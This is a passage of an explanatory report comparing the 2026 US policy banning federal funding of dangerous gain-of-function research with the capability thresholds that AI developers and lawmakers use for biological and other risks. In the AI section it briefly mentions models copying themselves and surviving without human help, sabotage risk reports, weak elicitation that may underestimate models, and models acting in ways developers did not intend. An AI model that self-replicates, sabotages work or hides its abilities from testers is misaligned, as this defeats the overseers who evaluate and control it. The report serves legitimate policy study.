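| Outcome | Routine research that could fit the words |
|---|---|
| The agent becomes more harmful | Restoring a weakened laboratory strain to its natural virulence |
| A beneficial immune response or a vaccine works less well against it | Studying which changes in a virus would make a vaccine fail |
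| It resists useful drugs or preventive measures, or evades detection | Finding out how readily a bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug |
| It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread | Making a live vaccine strain last longer in storage |
| It infects different hosts or tissues | Developing a mouse model of a human disease |
| People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it | Breeding laboratory animals that can catch a human disease |
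| The work creates or restores an eradicated or extinct agent | Rebuilding an old virus to study a past pandemic |

These are almost the same seven effects for which HHS told its reviewers to take extra care in 2017, and they date back to the 2012 policy on dual use research. The main changes are that harm to animals and plants now counts throughout, and that a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms.

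In 2017, reviewers used the effects only to decide where to look more closely once a project was in the category. In 2026, any one of the effects, in any biological agent, meets half of the definition of research that the government will not fund.

### "Significant negative societal consequences"

The other half of the definition therefore has to separate research that could cause a catastrophe from research that produces a mouse model. The U.S. Government describes significant negative societal consequences as substantial harm to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also come from an "information hazard", which is knowledge that is dangerous if it spreads.

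This threshold is much lower than a severe pandemic. It also covers farm animals and food, which NSABB's 2016 definition did not. But the same ban could apply to outcomes as different in severity as a crop disease that costs exporters a year's sales and a virus that kills 50 million people.

Ignoring how likely an event is becomes harder to justify when the possible harms vary widely in severity, because differences in safety between laboratories can matter more than small differences in severity. Research on a crop disease in a secure greenhouse may well have lower expected harm than research on a slightly less damaging disease in a careless laboratory, yet only the research in the careless laboratory could receive federal money.

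The definition also takes benefits into account. A footnote to the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" instructs readers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the possible harm. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. A vaccine project with one of the seven outcomes might therefore fall outside the ban because it is useful. In 2017 the job of weighing benefits against risks went to an expert group after referral. Under the new policy, the researcher may have to do it to find out whether the project counts as DGOF research at all.

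### Where the ban ends and review begins

The policy's second category, "potential DGOF" research, covers less clear cases. This research "could potentially result" in one of the same seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences, but it may receive federal funds if an independent body reviews and recommends it. A banned project therefore differs from one that can go to review only in intention, actual results and the likelihood of the outcome.

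| Project whose consequences could be significant | Treatment |
|---|---|
| It aims at one of the outcomes, with a 2% chance of success | No federal funds |
| It has another aim but a "substantial risk" of the outcome | No federal funds |
| It has another aim but "could potentially" have the outcome | Independent review |
| It has another aim, and experts think the outcome possible but highly unlikely | Probably no special review |
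| It has the outcome unexpectedly | Immediate halt, and a report within 24 hours |

The hypothetical influenza study would now probably receive no federal money. It aims to learn whether the virus can adapt to spread between mammals, so it seeks one of the outcomes. Neither its 10% chance of success nor the laboratory's safety record makes a difference.

Counting intention in this way departs from the formula for expected harm, in which two projects with the same chance of the same outcome are equally dangerous. It has practical advantages, because reviewers can read an aim in a proposal more easily than they can estimate a probability, and scientists who want a result may keep trying until they get it. But applicants can reword their aims. A proposal "to make the virus transmissible" could describe the same experiments as one "to study the limits of transmissibility".

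When researchers are not aiming at the outcome, the decision depends on the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. The policy defines only one expression of likelihood, "has the potential", using the 2024 test of a "non-trivial likelihood". This is presumably meant as the lower limit for potential DGOF research, although the definition of that category is worded slightly differently. The category has no clear upper limit because "substantial risk" is undefined. An agency that puts "non-trivial" at 1% and "substantial" at 50% will send most doubtful projects to review, while with thresholds of 5% and 10%, few will go to review and many more will lose any chance of funding.

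Agencies could interpret "substantial risk" differently, as GAO had warned they could with "reasonably anticipated". The consequences are greater now, because one agency might refuse outright a project that another could review and fund. The problem was smaller under the 2025 order because its definition covered only research that would seek or achieve an outcome.

### Rules for foreign research

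The policy treats research abroad differently. It prohibits federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. This ban applies regardless of what the research could produce, so it would cover a harmless plant study. In other countries with inadequate oversight, agencies may fund research that could reasonably pose a threat only after assessing both the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

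Funding for a foreign institution can therefore depend on how good its oversight is, but even excellent containment makes no difference for an American laboratory if its project meets the definition of DGOF research.

### Declarations and independent review

Before applying for federal funds, every lead researcher must declare in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the project may fall into either category, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the work, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

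A single government-wide review body then examines potential DGOF projects. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and they must not have conflicts of interest in the research. They should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for work that is critical to national security or a declared emergency.

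Event likelihood matters again at this stage, at least in part, because the plan can include cybersecurity and limits on who may enter the laboratory, which make theft and misuse less likely. But the main purpose of the review is to make sure that the project does not become DGOF research. The policy's definition of the plan is confusing because it excludes any plan for allowing DGOF "or potential DGOF research", even though the body can recommend potential DGOF research for funding. The most natural interpretation is that researchers must change the experiments until the dangerous outcome is no longer likely.

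The new body should be more open than the HHS group that reviewed enhanced pathogens. It has to provide its members' names and publish its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. In January 2026, GAO found that HHS did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions and report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work to its main funding agency every year. The ban itself applies only to federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Congress has considered several bills on the subject, and GAO describes two from March 2025 that would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research.

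### Audits and penalties

Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative declarations, in which researchers state that their work is not covered. This is perhaps the most useful new feature, because a random sample can show how much dangerous research goes undeclared. Nobody could tell that from the four referrals under the 2017 rules. If auditors checked 1,000 declarations and found five mistakes, officials could estimate that about 0.5% of all negative declarations were wrong.

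But 25% is a maximum, and the body does not have to audit any declarations. If researchers submitted 20,000 negative declarations a year, auditing 25% would mean checking 5,000. At one expert-day each, that would occupy about 20 people all year, in addition to the ordinary reviews.

Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties apply to deliberate false declarations and also to failures to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF research. Agencies may treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the university.

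Mondaq's legal summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions may face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who knowingly make false claims for payment. An honest scientific disagreement should not make an institution liable, but universities will want to avoid having to prove that a disagreement was honest.

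Under these rules, a researcher who declares a harmless project as potential DGOF research faces paperwork and a delay of several months, while one who fails to declare a project that an auditor later considers dangerous could lose five years of funding. Many will probably declare too much or avoid the subject altogether, as many did during the 2014 pause. If so, the review body may receive so many harmless projects that it has less time for the dangerous ones.

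### Deadlines and the continuing suspension

Most of this system does not exist yet. The policy sets deadlines counted from 20 July 2026:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies' guidance for institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Committees, responsible officials and training at institutions, and new terms in grants and contracts |

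As of early October 2026, all three dates are still in the future, and neither the review body nor the guidance appears to be public. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, while another gives departments and agencies 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 28 July notice to researchers, uses the shorter period. The Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan, which should make interpretations more consistent but could also cause delays.

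The projects that NIH flagged under the 2025 order remain paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a project that reaches the review body on 17 November could wait until 15 February 2027 for a recommendation. By then some researchers would have gone about 20 months without the funding. The wait could be longer at institutions that have not set up their own committees and procedures, because potential DGOF proposals cannot go to an agency until those are in place.

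NIH is separately rewriting its laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend its safety guidelines from work with engineered genetic material to all biological hazards, and to strengthen local biosafety committees. NIH is accepting comments until 19 October. Such rules could make accidents less likely in every laboratory, including those whose research falls far outside the DGOF definition. They would not make DGOF research eligible for funding.

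### Supporters and critics

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the policy fulfilled his promise to strengthen oversight. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. On its page about the policy, the U.S. Government claims that the new policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with "a single, clear standard".

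Researchers now have a single standard instead of separate policies for listed agents and pandemic pathogens, but it is hardly clear. They have to judge whether a risk is "substantial" and whether the consequences would be "significant", which is at least as subjective as anything in the 2024 policy.

Officials have also exaggerated how new the approach is. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, quotes HHS describing the policy as focused on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". That contrast is fair for the older rules on dual use research, but not for the 2017 category for pandemic pathogens or Category 2 in the 2024 policy, neither of which had a list. The larger change is that meeting a definition based on consequences can now be enough to rule out federal funding.

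Some supporters like the policy mainly for this reason. The virologist Wain-Hobson wrote *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. He welcomed that the ban would cover experiments like the ferret studies of Fouchier and Kawaoka and the revival of the 1918 influenza virus. He also approved of reviewing uncertain cases individually, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

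In 2013 an NIH official thought the ferret studies would probably have met the new funding criteria for H5N1 research. If Wain-Hobson is right, they could not receive federal funds today, however good the laboratory. People who think nobody should make such viruses will consider this change overdue, but those who think the results helped health officials recognise dangerous natural strains will consider it a loss that no reviewer can prevent.

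Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven outcomes to the Fink report of 2004, which he considers excellent and neglected. But the Fink committee proposed its categories only as a reason for review, so a harmless experiment that fell within them would have faced little more than a short examination by a local committee. Including such an experiment does much more harm when it leads to a ban.

The critics include people who want stricter rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, saw promising measures in the 2025 order but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order also threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that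 even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that the 2026 policy's vague wording would complicate the rules.

Agencies could meet much of this criticism without changing the policy. Their guidance could give worked examples of research that does and does not pose a "substantial risk", state how severe a societal consequence must be, and confirm that standard work on tuberculosis and similar diseases is eligible for funding. The review body could then add real cases each year in its published recommendations. These steps would not satisfy scientists who object that the ban ignores a laboratory's safety, because that omission follows from the definition itself.

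## 2023 to 2026: capability thresholds for general-purpose AI models

A scientist who proposes a virus experiment can usually describe the organism it might produce. AI developers know less in advance, because a general-purpose model picks up many abilities in training that nobody chose individually. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in September 2023 to prepare for risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

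OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Capability thresholds are now the most common way developers of the most advanced models decide which risks to accept, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Companies use them to sort risks by "the potential magnitude of impact", in the words of the UC Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

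### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the graded containment standards for laboratories. ASL-2 was a basic set of safeguards, and ASL-3 a stricter set for more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels could do.

At first an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, so that an ASL described only safeguards and a list of capability thresholds determined when they were needed. It could then respond to one dangerous ability without reclassifying the whole model. The company also dropped one of its original triggers, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It had chosen that trigger while still working out what the threats were, and now thought that the degree of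 ability it had first considered did not justify ASL-3. A model that reached it would only undergo further tests.

The 2024 version also changed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive argument that a model was safely below a threshold, rather than rely only on a fixed set of tests. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that they were enough. Uncertainty about a model was therefore a reason to apply safeguards, whereas under the 2017 pathogen rules a project was reviewed only if experts expected a dangerous result.

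Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it had found the safeguards for the higher levels difficult or impossible to achieve alone. For example, RAND had concluded in a report on protecting model weights that nobody could yet reliably stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the old policy had presented some of these industry recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

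Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this change by arguing that the public's safety depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to delay its most capable models when it is clearly ahead, or when that is necessary to match competitors who all have strong safety measures. It also requires its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company to approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

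### The wording of a biological threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns new ones. The operative words of CB-1 can be sorted by the three factors of expected harm:

| Words in CB-1 | What a reader has to judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How much harm the weapon could do | Severity |
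| "the ability to significantly help" | Whether the model has the dangerous ability | Outcome likelihood |
| "create/obtain and deploy" | Whether the help covers using the weapon as well as making it | Outcome likelihood |
| "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Who could benefit from the help | Mostly outcome likelihood |
| No corresponding words | How many people would attempt an attack, and how often they would succeed | Event likelihood |

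In one respect, the likelihood of an outcome is easier to judge for an AI model than for a proposed experiment, because the developer can test the model once it exists. Any remaining uncertainty is about how well the tests reflect what people could do with the model.

The reference to people with basic technical backgrounds is partly about how likely an attack is, since there are far more science graduates than specialists in biological weapons. But the threshold does not require anyone to estimate how many of those graduates want to kill people. If the number of would-be attackers rose tenfold, the expected harm from the same model would rise about tenfold, but the threshold would not change.

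Anthropic considers event likelihood when it decides what safeguards are enough. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches CB-1 make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer can do this by showing that its filters are hard to get around or that its weights are hard to steal. The quality of the safeguards therefore affects whether a release is acceptable, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. The 2017 HHS framework treated laboratory safeguards the same way.

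CB-2 has a higher bar. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Footnotes make this more precise than most of the pathogen definitions:

- The harm has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.
- The people using the model are a realistic well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities.
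- Without the model, the team would need one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people.
- The comparison is with a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023.

Anthropic has changed this threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The February 2026 version referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the company adopted the current wording that May. Anthropic called the last change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

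The new wording could still make a practical difference. Suppose a model lets a well-funded team finish its work in half the time, but the team still needs a leading specialist for one difficult stage. This might well have counted as substantial help under an earlier version, but it would not meet a threshold that requires the model to substitute for the specialist. The new wording may describe the threat more accurately, but a company that rewrites a threshold while its own models are improving has an interest in the result, so outsiders have good reason to compare the versions.

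### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. It scored each model's risk from "low" to "critical", before and after safeguards. The company could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them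 during development. A model can be dangerous before its release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it or it acts in ways its developers did not intend.

OpenAI also has a test for choosing which risks deserve a threshold at all. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, a risk has to meet five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is a believable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
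2. *Measurable*: the company can test how close a model is to having the ability.
3. *Severe*: the harm would be very large. The framework's standard is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. *Net new*: people could not already cause the same harm as easily without advanced AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm would happen at once, or nobody could undo it.

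The first criterion requires OpenAI to judge likelihood roughly, but not to put a number on it. It makes sense to consider the last criterion alongside severity, because society can often correct a slow and reversible harm before it becomes very large. The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. It makes thresholds workable, but a risk can be severe even if nobody has a test for it. A company that relied only on this list would overlook dangers that are hard to test for, which may include some of the least understood.

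Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers can find such levels. Developers first identify plausible ways for someone to cause harm, then work out what a particular kind of attacker could do with a model's help. They use this to determine which level of ability matters, and design tests to detect when a model is approaching it.

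The researchers expect the levels to change over time. Setting them is feasible for current models and the next few generations, but it is much harder to know which safeguards would suit far more capable models. Society also adapts, so a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix most of those flaws.

These tests are informative only if testers try hard to get a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. But a developer that wants to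 release a model has little commercial reason to look for abilities that would delay the release, so outsiders should check how well it elicits them.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, and much less how likely this was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences.

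Other industries do set limits on likelihood. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year.

Koessler and colleagues saw several advantages in using similar risk thresholds for AI. These thresholds are defined by the harm society cares about, for which a model's abilities are only a proxy. Regulators could apply the same standard to the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would direct safety spending to where it reduces the most harm. A company that sets an acceptable level of risk in advance would also find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

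Their main objection to risk thresholds was that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Strict limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and they can have a lot of room to do so. In the dispute over altered influenza viruses, for example, two sets of experts started with the same accident records and reached probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

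There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators in different countries and industries have set limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

The three researchers therefore recommended a compromise. Companies should use risk thresholds to help decide where to put their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that society will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year because of AI. Then:

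**highest acceptable increase per attempt = 0.001 ÷ 20 = 5 in 100,000**

An attacker's chance of success could acceptably rise from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, so a model would reach the capability threshold if it made success six times as likely. But if 200 people a year attempt an attack, the acceptable increase per attempt is only 0.5 in 100,000, and a model would reach the threshold if it made success 1.5 times as likely.

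Setting a capability threshold in this way requires assuming how likely an event is, even if the final wording does not mention the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the threshold will be too high or too low, and testing the model will not reveal the error. Companies that never make the calculation do not have to guess the number of attackers, but they cannot show that their thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

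Later contributors have mostly disagreed about how soon companies should rely on numbers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) favors relying mainly on capability thresholds. It recommends that developers agree on a clear threshold while designing a test, so that they don't argue about it once they have seen the results. For example, the threshold could be that a model can write code that spreads through a computer network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Experts could easily agree on whether a model had met that threshold, but they would learn little from it about how many real attacks to expect.

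*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is much more critical. It gave one company's framework 0% on two measures of how it expressed its tolerance for risk, because the thresholds described severe dangers to the public without stating any probabilities. That description is fair, but a company could raise its score by publishing poorly supported probabilities, and it isn't obvious that this would make anyone safer.

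Some researchers are trying to improve numerical estimates of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a six-step method that turns evidence such as test results, uplift studies and incident reports into estimates of risk, and applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which divide an attack into linked events and assign each a probability that depends on the events before it. Analysts can then update one part of the estimate when they get new evidence about it, and see which uncertain step affects the result most. Cyberattacks are a promising place to start because they are frequent and leave records. Attempts to cause a pandemic are very rare, so similar models for biological weapons would depend far more on expert guesses.

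Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many now consider only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use inconsistent baselines. Anthropic compares CB-2 models with the best AI of 2023, while OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Comparing a model with its competitors' latest products can be misleading. If each new generation raises an attacker's chance of success by 20%, no single release looks very dangerous, but after five generations the chance is about 2.5 times as high. Koessler and colleagues warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

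They pointed out that the increase should also be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" leaves unclear whether doubling a tiny chance would count.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Developers have often applied safeguards before they knew whether a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic first did this in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous content.

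Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had enough knowledge to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The precaution settled what Anthropic should do with its own model, but it was much less useful for persuading governments or competitors to act, because the company could not tell them that anything dangerous had definitely happened.

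OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A precaution of this kind places a fairly small burden on research compared with the pathogen rules of 2026. If a model turns out to be harmless, the filters will have blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, a problem the developer can reduce by exempting trusted users. A harmless experiment that falls under the federal ban, by contrast, loses its funding. Companies can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a funding agency can, as long as the safeguards do not prevent the model's release.

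On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. The company began releasing Astra two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

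So even the highest rating did not stop the release. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had to stop developing any model that still scored critical with safeguards in place. Version 2 lets the company continue if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, so that judgement matters at least as much as the rating. Outsiders can assess it only if OpenAI explains how it tested the safeguards and what it found.

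In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reaching CB-2 would change the company's commitments less than the definitions might suggest. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections at CB-1, and at CB-2 it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The industry recommendations for CB-2 are much more demanding and include security that could probably keep well-resourced attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to meeting those recommendations on its own.

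The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

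Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced that threshold with a new one, which Anthropic redefined in April and again in July 2026. The company now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July it added that AI tools that make research dramatically faster would not meet the second test if overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed down. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect accelerating self-improvement. But equally capable tools could meet the test if those other sources had not slowed down, so the result depends partly on conditions outside the model.

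### Measuring uplift

Several of these thresholds depend on *uplift*, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Written tests do not measure uplift, because a model may answer a virologist's questions correctly without being much use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Each person was randomly assigned to use either ordinary internet sources alone or those sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google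 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped people finish.

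Other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, and the range includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

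The trial was also too small to answer the question reliably. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, so it could have missed a difference that would matter a great deal for public safety.

The effect may have been modest for several reasons. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers in a task that required detailed sequence analysis, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

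The result does not set an upper limit on how much AI can help an attacker. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and a model might help more or less with those steps. A determined attacker might also practise for longer than eight weeks. Models have improved since August 2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Anthropic has complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

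A larger trial would narrow the range, but it could not determine by itself whether a model has crossed CB-1, because Anthropic does not define how much help is "significant". In the invented example above, the threshold with 20 attackers a year would be 6 times, which is above the trial's whole range. With 200 attackers a year, it would be 1.5 times, which is inside the range, so the same trial could not show whether the model exceeds it. The comparison is rough, since succeeding at a laboratory task is different from succeeding in an attack, but it shows that better evidence about uplift is most useful once a company has decided how much uplift it will accept.

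### Triggers in law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided writing their own capability thresholds. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a threshold for training computation, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

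Like a list of pathogens, a limit on training computation is easy for officials to check and lets developers know in advance whether the rule applies. But computation is a proxy that can fail, since a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the limit. Koessler and colleagues think it suitable only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. The EU uses it in roughly this way. Exceeding the limit leads to tests and other duties, but the law does not prohibit the model.

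California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, combines a computation threshold with a description of harm. It covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and the largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This level of harm is much lower than that in Anthropic's CB-2, and applying the phrase "foreseeable and material" requires a rough judgement of likelihood. Anthropic still uses "catastrophic" in a more extreme sense in its own policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

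SB 53 requires developers to publish the thresholds they use and explain how they respond to them, but developers choose both the thresholds and the response. A developer could comply with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, though it would have to defend this choice in public. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes SB 53 as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, which makes the law sound stricter than it is.

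New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 includes audits, which address a weakness of rules that rely on a company's own account. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards its framework requires. An auditor would find it much harder to judge whether the company set its thresholds in the right place, and would need some estimate of how likely harmful events are.

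## 2023 to 2026: pathogen categories applied to biological AI models

Biological AI models learn mainly from genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements rather than ordinary text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein or propose a sequence that does not exist in nature. A model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity could help scientists update a vaccine or help someone make the virus more dangerous. The pathogen rules also concern properties such as immune escape, so researchers can apply them more directly to biological models than to chatbots.

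### A lower computation threshold

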